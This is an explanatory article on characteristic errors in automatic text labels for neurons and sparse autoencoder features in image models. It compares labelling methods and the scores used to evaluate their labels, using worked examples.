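# Characteristic errors in automatic labels for the units of image models

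## How units in image models get automatic labels

An image model is a neural network that turns a picture, layer by layer, into numbers that other software can use, such as the probability that a photo shows a tabby cat or a compact code for finding similar photos. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each part of the network does, so a trained model has a very large number of parts without names. Automatic labelling is an attempt to name them. A program checks which pictures make a part respond and gives that part a short text label, such as "dog" or "spider web".

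These labels are often useful, but they are also fairly often wrong, and in recurring ways. Some are too broad or too narrow. Others name something that tends to appear in the same images as what the unit detects, cover only one of several things the unit responds to, or fit only the images that produce its strongest responses. Some reflect the method's word list or image collection more than the unit itself.

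### Units, and why people label them

A *unit* is a part of an image model that gives one number per image. That number is the unit's *activation*, and a high value means a strong response. The simplest unit is a single neuron, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a unit to be any function that turns an input into one number, including a weighted combination of neurons.

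In a convolutional network, a common design for image models, each small filter slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of responses, one for each position. This grid, called a *channel*, is what researchers mean by a "neuron" in such a network. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) averages the grid to get one number per image. A *sparse autoencoder feature* comes from an extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. The extra network re-expresses those activations as a larger set of parts, only a few of them active at a time, and researchers hope that each part has one meaning. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to each patch of an image separately and keeps each feature's highest value. A small bird in the corner of a photo can therefore fully activate such a feature, but it might barely change a channel's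 average.

Researchers can usually describe units well by looking through pictures themselves, but the work is slow. CLIP-Dissect labels every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in about four minutes. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used labels in three ways. They worked out which kinds of unit matter most in a model. They searched for units that respond to human faces in models whose training photos had the faces blurred out. They also found units that respond to written text, which was correlated with certain classes in one training set. When they deleted those units, the classifier made fewer mistakes on test images where the text was misleading.

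Wrong labels matter a bit more in newer work. Stammer and colleagues build classifiers that reach each decision through a few dozen sparse autoencoder features, so that a person can see which concepts counted for an image. If a feature has the wrong name, the person gets the wrong reason for the decision. Stammer and colleagues therefore want a human to check the names, even when a good automatic method has proposed them.

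### One unit, three steps

Nearly all labelling methods choose images as evidence, produce candidate words, and then select one label, though they differ greatly in how they carry out these steps. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) gives a full trace of the process for neuron 1255, a unit in a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes from Places365, a large collection of photos of places.

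**Choosing images.** A method's *probing set* is the set of images on which it records activations. The probing set for neuron 1255 came from ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 object classes. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran 50 photos from each class through the network and averaged the neuron's activation within each class. Many other methods keep only the *top-activating images*, the few with the highest activations.

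The starting list of candidate labels for neuron 1255 held the five best-scoring class names and five random ones for variety. "Pool table" scored highest at 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62, while "chocolate sauce" came last at 0.06. If the procedure had stopped there, it would have labeled the neuron a pool-table detector. A language model then received the names with their scores and proposed one phrase in each of ten rounds, though three times it only repeated a name from the starting list. Its second proposal, "flat surface", scored 0.11, and its third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46. No proposal in the remaining rounds came close ("iron" scored 0.23 and "weight bar" 0.64). When finally asked for a more general summary, the model produced "table-based exercise", which scored 0.66.

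The score for each phrase on the list is the neuron's average activation over five pictures that a text-to-image model made from that phrase. The phrase with the highest score becomes the label, which in this case is "weightlifting".

This way of selecting is a version of the *generated-image test*, which many researchers also use to check finished labels. A text-to-image model makes new pictures from the label, and the tester runs them through the image model to measure how strongly the unit responds. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron in a ResNet-18 whose top-activating images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron's activation rate, a measure of how reliably the pictures set it off, was 0.26 for pictures made from the beard label and 0.98 for those made from the coat label.

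"Weightlifting" is clearly a better label for neuron 1255 than "pool table", but it doesn't explain why the neuron also responds to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues concede that the search concentrated on weightlifting and left out other things the neuron might respond to. They also think that "table-based exercise" captures the broader idea behind the neuron. This is harder to accept, because pictures of table-based exercise got less than half the response that weightlifting got, and less than pool tables alone. A simpler reading is that the neuron responds to two things, and that the language model came up with a shared theme because it was instructed to find what the top phrases have in common.

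### The main families of methods

Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is the oldest automatic method in common use. It uses Broden, a set of images in which nearly every region is labelled for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Broden's 1,197 labels are also the candidate labels for units. For each unit, the method marks the image regions where the activation is in the unit's own top 0.5%, measures how far they overlap with the regions for each concept, and keeps the concept with the greatest overlap. The unit counts as a detector if its overlap score is above 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten ResNet-152 units that the project's web page displays as detectors of houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes score only 0.087 to 0.293, so the threshold is less lax than it sounds.

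Captioning methods do without a fixed list of answers. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, takes a unit's 15 top-activating images, with the active regions marked, and feeds them to a captioning model. The training data for that model were 60,000 descriptions that people had written for the marked images of 20,000 units. MILAN then picks, from 50 candidate descriptions, the description *d* with the highest value of

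$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where *E* is the set of marked images, *p(d | E)* is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as *d*, and *p(d)* is the probability that a person would use *d* for any unit at all. Subtracting the second term, with a weight λ of 0.2, counts against stock phrases. The reason for it is that people shown such images often write something true but generic, like "text" for a unit that responds specifically to text on screens. At its best MILAN arrives at labels no ordinary word list would contain. One unit is active on grass near animals but not on grass without them, and its label is "grass around animals".

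In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) built a captioning method called Describe-and-Dissect from existing components. A captioning model describes each top-activating image, GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate phrases, and the method uses generated images to choose among them. In some recent work, the language model that writes the label gets no images. In an example from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), it gets only captions of image patches, each with an activation between 0 and 10. The list for one sparse autoencoder feature included a grassy field at 5 and a cloudy sky at 6, which suggests how hard the task can be.

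Matching methods again use a fixed list, but they don't need hand-drawn regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how similar any image is to any piece of text. CLIP-Dissect scores every image in the probing set against every entry in a *concept vocabulary*, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and returns the word whose scores best fit the unit's activations. Since the images need no annotation, a user can change the image set or the vocabulary without changing the other.

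The last method uses agents, which repeat the steps as often as needed. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, in which a model that handles both text and images writes small programs to run experiments on a unit. MAIA usually begins by fetching the 15 top-activating images. Then it might generate new images or edit existing ones (in one experiment it gave a horse antelope horns), measure the unit's response, and revise its hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from very few images. Stammer and colleagues consider agents too expensive for the thousands of features in a full sparse autoencoder, and recommend them only for the few dozen that a classifier ends up using. They note that the common practice elsewhere is a single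 pass with CLIP.

### Where the errors come in

Two of the errors can arise from the choice of images. The first is naming a *co-occurring feature*, which is often present when the unit responds but does not drive the response. A method can easily make this error without *contrastive images*, which look much like the top-activating images but activate the unit weakly. For example, every top-activating image for the unit for grass around animals contains grass, so the label "grass" fits them all. An image of an empty meadow would count against that label because it activates the unit weakly. The second error comes from using few images. MAIA starts with 15 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, or 0.03%. A label that fits those 15 perfectly may still poorly describe what the unit does at more ordinary levels of activation.

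A method can miss the right label because the word list doesn't include it. "Weightlifting" was not among the class names that started the list for neuron 1255, so a method confined to those names could not have found it. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will not score well. The image set can cause a similar error one step earlier if it contains no pictures of what the unit responds to.

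A *polysemantic* unit has several meanings, and giving it only one label is an error in the selection step. Bau and colleagues observed that one unit may detect several concepts, but kept only the top-ranked label for their analysis. Neuron 1255 likewise received only the label "weightlifting", which ranked above "pool table".

Labels that are too broad or too narrow are harder to trace to a single step. Such a label must first become a candidate, either because the vocabulary has nothing more specific than "animal" or because a caption includes too much detail. The method must then select it, which depends on how the method scores labels.

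### How to score a label

The relevant standard for these errors comes from Oikarinen and colleagues, who consider a label good to the extent that it predicts which images activate the unit and which do not. Describing the unit's effect on the model's output is a separate aim. For example, a unit might respond to snow and, through its connections to later layers, make the answer "husky" more likely. "Snow" would then correctly describe what activates the unit but not its effect on the output. Oikarinen and colleagues regard describing that effect as equally important but think it may need its own methods.

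A score compares two lists of numbers, each with one entry for each of the *n* images in the probing set. In the *activation vector* **a**, *aᵢ* is the unit's activation on image *i*. The *concept vector* **c** records whether the labelled concept is present, with *cᵢ* equal to 1 if image *i* contains it and 0 if not. The entries of **c** can come from an annotated dataset, another model's estimates, or people, in which case *cᵢ* may be the fraction of raters who found the concept in the image.

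Three common scores need plain yes-or-no values. So let *Aᵢ* be 1 if the activation on image *i* is in some top fraction, say the top 5%, and 0 otherwise, and let *Cᵢ* be *cᵢ* rounded to 0 or 1. *Recall* is the share of strongly activating images that contain the labelled concept:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

*Precision* is the share of images containing the concept that strongly activate the unit:

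$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

*Intersection over union*, or IoU, divides the number of images that have both properties by the number that have at least one. Network Dissection's overlap score is IoU counted in pixels instead of images.

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i A_i + \sum_i C_i - \sum_i A_i C_i}$$

The *correlation score* needs no cut-off between strong and weak. It uses the activations as they are, over the whole image set:

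$$\text{Correlation} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_c}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each vector. It reaches 1 when the two vectors rise and fall exactly together and is around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

Some papers swap the terms precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation. Other researchers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so they call precision what is called recall above, and vice versa.

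The most familiar human check of a unit's label measures recall. People look at the images that activate the unit most and say whether the label fits each one, and the recall is the share of yes answers. They don't look at images that did not activate the unit, which saves a lot of work but means the check can't detect a label that also fits many of those images.

Oikarinen and colleagues show the problem with a toy example. The probing set has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit responds only to pets, so it is active on the first three images, and **A** is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). For the label "dog", the concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Two of the three active images contain a dog, so recall is 0.67. Both dog images activate the unit, so precision is 1. For "animal", the concept vector is all ones. Every active image contains an animal,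 so recall is 1, but only three of the six animals activate the unit, so precision is 0.5.

| Label | Images with the concept | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct label is "pet". It ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, but it has the highest IoU. The published example leaves out correlation. Calculating it by hand, with the activations as ones and zeros, gives 0.71 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". Correlation is undefined for "animal" because its concept vector never varies.

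Precision and recall also help to distinguish other errors. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a polysemantic unit behaves roughly like an "or" of several concepts, so a label that names just one of them is too narrow and has low recall. A label that names a co-occurring feature is usually too broad, which lowers its precision. For example, all the images that strongly activate a unit may contain grass, but many other images of grass do not activate it. A label that fits only the strongest responses is harder to classify, because its scores depend on where the cut-off is set. Its recall could be excellent on the top 0.1% of images and poor on the top 5%.

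## Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label is too broad if it covers more than the unit responds to, and too narrow if it covers less. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues call the label "animals" too broad for a unit that responds only to dogs, and "black cat" too narrow for a unit that responds to all cats. They think that most labelling failures in practice are closely connected to one of these two errors. If they are right, anyone checking a label could find most of these failures by looking for low precision and low recall.

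### Do other errors reduce to these two?

The argument depends on a very liberal definition of a concept, which Oikarinen and colleagues take to be anything that a text can describe, including "flying bird" or a compound such as "water OR river". Every unit then has one true concept, though it may be long and awkward, and a label is wrong to the extent that it differs from that concept. If a unit responds only to birds in flight, the label "bird" is too broad because it leaves out the context. By the same reasoning, a label that gives only one of a unit's several meanings is too narrow. A label for a co-occurring feature is too broad, assuming that all the strongly activating images share that feature.

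A label that names a co-occurring feature can be both too broad and too narrow, because the feature may not appear in all the images that activate the unit. Suppose that a unit responds to sled dogs and that 100 images in the probing set activate it strongly. If 80 of those images contain snow, and 400 images in the whole set contain snow, the label "snow" has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2. Snow might still appear in all of the top 15 images, so a method that uses only those images could miss the 20 strongly activating images without snow.

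Any wrong label covers some images it shouldn't, misses some it should cover, or both, so every error can be classified as too broad, too narrow, or both. This classification is less useful for repairing labels. If a unit responds to dogs, narrowing the label "animals" can eventually produce "dogs", but narrowing "snow" only produces "fresh snow" or "snow on a trail", so someone has to find a different word.

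Oikarinen and colleagues also test scoring methods by simulating these two errors separately. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they randomly delete about half of the images that fit the correct label. To imitate one that is too broad, they add random images until the list is about twice as long. Replacing the random additions with real broader categories gave essentially the same results. Neither change produces a label that both misses some correct images and includes some wrong ones, so the tests don't show how a scoring method would rate "snow" as a label for the sled-dog unit.

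The reduction also requires a true concept to compare the label with. Some units have no known theme, and labelling methods usually give them vague labels. These labels may well have low precision, as "animals" does for the dog unit, but there is no equivalent of "dogs" to replace them with.

### How summaries become too broad

Describe-and-Dissect, a captioning method that Bai and colleagues built from existing models, is a useful example of how broad labels arise because its prompts and several of its failures are public. It first adds crops to the probing set. For a top-activating image, it takes the unit's grid of responses, finds the threshold that best separates strong positions from weak ones, draws boxes around the strong regions and cuts out the largest. It then picks the images with the highest activations from among the whole photos and crops, and the captioning model BLIP describes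 each one.

From here on, the language model, GPT-3.5, works only with text. It first shortens each caption by removing unnecessary detail. It then produces five candidate labels of one to five words, each meant to represent "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities between the captions.

This very likely leads to broad labels. The captions all come from images that activate the unit, so none of them can show that a phrase is too broad, and when they differ, a more general category is the easiest way to cover most of them. The examples in the prompt also encourage broad labels. One gives "multicolored textiles" as the common feature of five captions, which include a purple background, a white windmill with a red door and a beige linen texture. The other gives "red-themed scenes" for captions that include a red tractor, a red dress and a red Chevrolet. Describe-and-Dissect later produced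 "green-themed imagery", "blue-themed scenes" and "dark-themed imagery" for units in the early layers of a ResNet-50. Those units may really respond to colours, but the prompt probably influenced the wording.

Bai and colleagues discuss four neurons in a ResNet-50 that the method labeled badly. The middle column gives their own reading of the images, which they did not test.

| Neuron | What it seems to respond to | What went wrong |
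|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, no. 193 | No clear theme, or several | Generic label, "patterned items" |
| Layer 3, no. 515 | Animal ears | Label left out the ears and added "resting" |
| Layer 4, no. 1880 | Line patterns | Method did not detect the lines |
| Layer 3, no. 106 | Something less obvious | Label fixed on one specific element |

Bai and colleagues say the method defaults to vague labels such as "patterned items" when a neuron is uninterpretable or polysemantic.

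A caption for a photo of a dog on a sofa is likely to mention the dog and that it is lying down, but not its ears, and a language model given only the caption cannot recover that detail. This is probably also why the label includes "resting". The label covers sleeping animals whose ears are out of sight and excludes alert ones with their ears up, so it is broader than "animal ears" in one way and narrower in another.

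Something similar happened with the lines, which were part of other things in the pictures, such as natural scenery. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a method probably can't detect purely visual elements if it turns images into text before looking for a label.

Bai and colleagues tested whether a better language model would help by trying GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 on 26 neurons in the network's final layer, where the correct label is known because each neuron stands for one class. On one measure of text similarity to the class name, the score rose from 0.14 with GPT-3.5 to 0.45 and 0.47 with the other two models. But GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 on the same measure over all 1,000 neurons in that layer, so the 26 neurons were probably a bad sample for it. Bai and colleagues also replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, which takes images as input, and found that the labels were similar in many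 cases. All of these models are now old, and a current model given the images might well detect the ears. It would still have no examples of what fails to activate the unit unless the method supplied them.

### Why broad labels look good

Human ratings of Describe-and-Dissect are good evidence that its labels fit the units' strongest responses, but almost none that they are specific enough. Raters judged whether a label accurately described most of a unit's ten top-activating images, so "animal" would have passed for a unit that responds only to pets. On the ResNet-50, they gave Describe-and-Dissect's labels an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.21 for MILAN, and chose its label as the best of four about half the time.

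Comparing labels with human descriptions can favor vague labels. Bai and colleagues took 103 neurons from a ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three descriptions collected for MILAN were reasonably similar, and measured how close each method's labels came to those descriptions. They then gave every neuron the same label, "depictions", which scored higher than all the methods. On one similarity measure it scored 0.786, against 0.777 for Describe-and-Dissect, and on another 0.250, against 0.197 for CLIP-Dissect, the best method on that measure. People describe the same neuron so differently that a word with almost no content can come closer to their descriptions, on average, than a method's label does. Bai and colleagues concluded that these descriptions should not serve as the correct answers when comparing methods.

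Broad labels make it harder to find the right neuron for a class, and another experiment by Bai and colleagues gives some idea of how much. They took class names from other image collections, found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest to each name, and checked how well that neuron's activation alone could pick out the class. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For CIFAR-10, a collection with ten everyday classes, the average was 0.59 with MILAN's labels and 0.70 with Describe-and-Dissect's. They suspect that MILAN's labels are too generic to lead to the right neuron.

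Zaigrajew and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that MILAN's descriptions are too specific and miss broad concepts. Both complaints could be right about different units. The search experiment shows that MILAN's labels are less useful for finding a class, but either error can have that effect. Measuring the precision and recall of the same labels would show whether they are too broad or too narrow.

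### Crops and masks

Describe-and-Dissect uses crops because a caption for a whole photo tends to mention things unrelated to the unit. Bai and colleagues show examples in which adding crops removes them, but concede that crops alone can lead to vague or misleading labels. For neuron 120 in layer 3, the crops show such small regions that the captioning model is prone to describe the wrong thing. The theme, dogs, becomes evident only from two whole photos.

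Their other example is less convincing. Neuron 64 in layer 1 is labelled "blue" from crops alone and "aquatic" from whole photos, and Bai and colleagues regard "aquatic" as the more nuanced concept. Units this early in a network tend to respond to colours and textures, so "blue" may be the better label. It is if blue cars and blue shirts also activate the neuron, because water would then just be something that often appears with the colour.

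Zaigrajew and colleagues question whether cropping is viable at all. They think crops often make little sense as images, so the captioning model produces overly broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures". They point out that FALCON, an earlier method that also relies on crops, did poorly in similar tests.

Their evidence is a comparison on 100 neurons from each of several networks, with two different scores. The first is a generated-image test, and gives the probability that an image made from the label activates the unit more than a random photo does. The second is a correlation score, with another model's estimate of how well each photo fits the label. The table leaves out two networks of a different design, called vision transformers, because a bug in the cropping code affected Describe-and-Dissect there. (Zaigrajew and colleagues don't expect that fixing the bug would close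 the gap.)

| Network and training photos | Score | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, objects | Generated images | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| | Correlation | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | Generated images | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| | Correlation | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, objects | Generated images | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| | Correlation | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
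| ResNet-50, scenes | Generated images | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| | Correlation | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.057 |

Describe-and-Dissect scores lowest of the three on every network when the score uses generated images, but its correlations are higher than CLIP-Dissect's on all four networks and higher than LINE's on the two trained on scenes. The correlations are all tiny and vary a lot between neurons, so any single difference is weak evidence, but the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that crops ruin the labels.

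A likely explanation is that scoring labels with generated images favours specific ones, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge. Pictures of "various perched creatures" will include some that a unit for, say, parrots hardly responds to, and these lower the score. The correlation score also falls when a label is too broad, but it rises when the label covers activating photos that a narrower one would miss. So the labels may well be broad, but the first score seems to overstate the problem. The comparison also did not include a version of Describe-and-Dissect without crops, and summarising varied captions could produce "various perched creatures" from whole photos too.

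*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) uses masks instead of boxes to mark the image regions that highly activate a unit. A mask can follow the outline of an irregular region and block out everything else, whereas a box around a curved railing, for example, also contains whatever is behind it. SAND then uses CLIP to match these regions to concepts. On a ResNet-50, 23% of the images generated from SAND's labels activated the unit as strongly as its top 0.1% of images, compared with 16% for CLIP-Dissect's and 10% for MILAN's.

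That is a clear gain, and it suggests that SAND's labels are less often too broad or simply wrong. But Oikarinen and colleagues classify this type of test as a measure of precision, and a label that is too narrow can have perfect precision. The result therefore doesn't show whether SAND's labels cover everything the unit responds to.

Masks meant to remove irrelevant material can also make labels too broad when a unit depends on context. MILAN's unit for grass around animals is active on the grass, so a mask that hides everything else would hide the animals and leave "grass" as the obvious label.

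### How labels become too narrow

A label can easily be too narrow if it describes only one image. When Bai and colleagues removed the summarising step from Describe-and-Dissect, one neuron received the label "pile of oranges", which fitted a single top-activating image, although the images shared only the colour orange. Summarising prevents this error but risks making labels too broad, and it isn't obvious how to get the balance right from captions alone.

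Summarising also doesn't help if the images are nearly identical. Suppose the unit that responds to all cats responds slightly more to black ones. Its top 15 images might then all show black cats, so every caption would mention the colour and any sensible summary would keep it. This can happen fairly easily with a collection like the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photos of each class, enough for a single class to fill all 15 places.

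The selection step can then favour the narrow candidate. In Describe-and-Dissect, a text-to-image model makes ten images from each of the five candidate labels, and the method ranks all 50 by the unit's activation, with 1 as the strongest. Each candidate gets the score

$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i^2$$

where *r₁* to *r₅* are the ranks of its five best images. The method converts these scores into an order of merit and combines it with a measure of how similar the generated images are to the original top-activating ones.

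The label "pile of oranges" would probably do well in this test. All ten of its images would be full of the colour orange, and the procedure doesn't look for other orange things that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues note that tests based on generated images include only some of the images that fit a label, which biases the tests towards labels that are too specific.

The score also penalizes broad labels fairly lightly, because it counts only the best five of ten images. If half of the pictures made from "animal" showed pets, the label could do nearly as well as "pet" for a pet unit. In practice, the selection step still seems to make labels more specific. For one neuron, it replaced "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings". Across 200 neurons in the ResNet-50, it raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97, with no change in the first layer. The improvement is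 small for a step that needs 50 new images per neuron, and the ratings could not have shown whether a label had become too specific for the unit's weaker responses.

LINE ends its search by asking for a more general phrase, a step intended to correct narrow labels. This step produced "table-based exercise" for neuron 1255. In a run with 20 rounds of search, it supplied the final label for about 4% of neurons. Zaigrajew and colleagues call the gains marginal, though they note that the step contributes more than a single ordinary round. It also adds little computing time, because image generation takes up 88% of LINE's total and the step needs only one more set of five images.

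The broader summary label rarely wins because LINE keeps whichever phrase has the highest average activation, and a more general phrase usually produces more varied pictures, some of which activate the unit less. The prompt for the summary also favors specific, falsifiable labels over broad or vague ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that future work might get better results in practice by choosing labels with scores like those Oikarinen and colleagues recommend, such as correlation.

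### Naming a feature together with its parents

Sparse autoencoder features can get bad names for a different reason. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a nested sparse autoencoder, which divides its 8,192 features into six groups. In training, the first group of about 65 features has to reconstruct the model's activations as well as it can by itself, and so do the first two groups together, then the first three, and so on. This encourages the early features to capture general things such as potatoes, while the later ones only need to add what the earlier ones leave out.

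Each feature has a vector that describes its contribution to the reconstruction. A common way to name a feature is to compare this vector with CLIP's vectors for a long list of words and choose the closest word. This works for general features, but a specific feature's vector holds only the difference between the specific thing and the general one, and that difference may not resemble the vector of any sensible word. Wittenmayer and colleagues show a feature for baked potatoes that received the name "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. "Too broad" or "too narrow" doesn't describe this error well, because the label names an unrelated object.

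Their solution is to add the vectors of the more general features, which they call parents, back to the feature's own vector before looking for a name:

$$\text{label}(j) = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\Big(d_j + \sum_{i \in P(j)} d_i + b,\ T(v)\Big)$$

Here *dⱼ* is the vector of feature *j*, *P(j)* is the set of its parents, *b* is a constant that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, and *T(v)* is CLIP's vector for the word or phrase *v*. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the full version, each feature's vector is also weighted according to how active that feature is in the image patches that most strongly activate *j*, and parents with stronger links to *j* count for more. Including the potato parent changes the name from "Inspiron" to "baked potato".

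Wittenmayer and colleagues find the parents by checking which features are active in the same small patches of an image. Feature *i* becomes a parent of *j* if at least 75% of *j*'s total activation occurs in patches where *i* is also active. Patches matter because cows and fields often appear in the same photo, so a method that used only whole photos might make "field" a parent of "cow".

Wittenmayer and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini whether the names of the ten most active features in a photo matched something visible in it. CFM's names did so 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from its own features. For two earlier systems, the advantages over random names were 26.2 and 20.4 points. The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adding the parents, because the systems also differ in how they learn features and in the words available for naming them. Broad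 names also pass this test easily. A dog feature named "animal" would pass on a photo of a dog, because a dog is an animal. The comparison with random names only partly corrects for this.

The method also needs a reliable hierarchy, and CFM's is decent but imperfect. Another model compared 1,000 pairs of parent and child features and identified a clear parent in 376. Its choice matched CFM's in 300 of those, or 80%. In the other 76, the general feature may have received the specific one's vector, which could make its name too narrow. The method can't help with an ordinary neuron in a network like ResNet-50, because it requires vectors that CLIP can compare directly with words.

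Some names remain too broad even with a sensible hierarchy. Wittenmayer and colleagues found that several features below "sun lounger" had overly general names, although the features were coherent and in the right places. They suggest that the word list may lack the right terms, or that CLIP's text and image vectors may not match well for such fine distinctions. The correction could also contribute, since adding a parent's vector moves the result closer to the parent's name.

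## Labels that name what appears alongside the feature

A label can fit all of a unit's top-activating images and still name something that has no effect on the unit. Suppose a unit responds to cartons, and the photos that activate it most strongly also show cats. Those photos alone give a labeling method no good basis for producing "carton" rather than "cat". The method may well produce "cat", since captions tend to mention an animal before the carton it is sitting in.

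### A carton unit with cats in its top images

The numbers in this example are invented. A probing set has 10,000 images, and 100 of them show cartons. The unit responds strongly to those 100 and to no others. Cats appear in 60 of the carton images and in 500 images across the whole set, and all of the unit's top ten images contain a cat.

| Label | Top ten images it fits | Images with the concept | Recall | Precision |
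|---|---|---|---|---|
| carton | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 10 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| cat in a carton | 10 | 60 | 0.6 | 1 |

The top ten images can't separate these labels, but the rest of the probing set can. "Cat" fits all ten, yet only 60 of the 500 cat images activate the unit, so the label's precision is 0.12. The other 440 show cats without cartons. The unit also activates on 40 images of cartons without cats, which is evidence against both "cat" and "cat in a carton".

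All ten top images can contain cats even though only 60% of the carton images do, because top images are selected for how strongly the unit responds to them. People usually photograph a cat in a box from close up, so the carton fills more of the frame than it would in a photo of a storeroom, and the unit responds more strongly. If ten carton images were drawn at random, the chance that all of them would contain cats would be about 1 in 230.

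Looking at more of the activating images would help in this example, because 40 of them have no cat. It wouldn't help if every carton in the collection had a cat in it. Photos of cats on sofas would still rule out "cat", but to choose between "carton" and "cat in a carton", someone would have to find or make a picture of an empty carton.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert discussed this problem in *Feature Visualization* (2017), well before language models began to write labels. Their article is about making a picture that strongly activates a unit by adjusting the picture step by step. They argued that such pictures can separate what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. But Zaigrajew and colleagues note that early versions often looked unrealistic, and that this kind of optimisation often exploits visual noise that a person can't interpret.

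### Spiders, resorts and close-ups

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from trained models. Existing methods labelled one sparse autoencoder feature "spider" or "garden spider", and almost all of its top images show a spider. But pictures generated from those labels activate the feature only weakly, and "spider web" is a much better label. The image with the fifth-highest activation shows a web with no spider, so in this case a careful person could have found the error from the top images alone.

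Another example is a ResNet-50 neuron that SemanticLens labelled "resort area". SemanticLens is a matching method that averages CLIP's vectors for a unit's top images and returns the label with the closest vector. Bouanani and colleagues' own method chose "thatch palm", and a third method chose "palm". "Resort area" probably describes the scenery, but it's less clear that "thatch palm" is better than "palm". Thatch palms are common around such resorts, so the species could be as incidental as the resort.

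For a feature that responds to snow, the labels from different methods ranged from "sled dog" to "snow-covered ground". On average, pictures made from the label "sled dog" produced 26% of the feature's highest activation on real photos, compared with 93% for pictures made from "snow-covered ground".

In the most worrying example, several methods labelled one feature of a skin-image model "trichoscopic close-up", an imaging technique for hair and scalp. Anyone relying on that label might conclude that the model was responding to the imaging technique rather than the patient. Bouanani and colleagues found that similar images taken with the same technique activated the feature weakly, so the technique can't explain the response. Their method produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. The weakly activating images are good evidence against the old label but weaker evidence for the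 new one. Bouanani and colleagues did not ask people to judge the labels, and they say that experts need to check medical ones.

These are selected examples, and they don't show how common the error is.

### Removing the words that both sets share

FALCON, which Kalibhat and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to solve the problem with contrastive images. *CoSy* (2024), which presents a benchmark for labels, briefly describes the method. FALCON takes a unit's top-activating images and crops them to the regions that matter most. CLIP then compares the crops with captions from a very large collection to find matching concepts. FALCON also extracts concepts from images that activate the unit weakly, and removes these from the first list.

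For the carton unit, the first list might contain "cat", "fur", "carton" and "cardboard". A second list, from photos of cats on sofas, might contain "cat", "fur" and "cushion". Removing the shared words from the first list leaves "carton" and "cardboard", which correctly describe the unit.

FALCON's word removal is also fragile. If one of the sofa photos included a cardboard scratching post, FALCON might remove "cardboard" too. Bouanani and colleagues point out that deleting a partly relevant word may leave only less accurate ones.

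FALCON also covers few units, since only about 20% of neurons met its criteria for being explainable. Many of the others responded to several distinct concepts, so Kalibhat and colleagues turned to groups of neurons that are active together. According to Bouanani and colleagues, this requires searching many combinations, with settings that are very sensitive to the model and dataset. It also doesn't help much if someone wants a label for a particular neuron.

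### Asking a model for the difference

Bouanani and colleagues use contrastive images both to produce candidate labels and to choose among them. To produce the candidates, they give a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, two grids of nine images. One grid holds top-activating images, and the other a contrastive image for each of them. They ask the model for three concepts, of up to four words each, that appear in every image in the first grid and are absent from the second.

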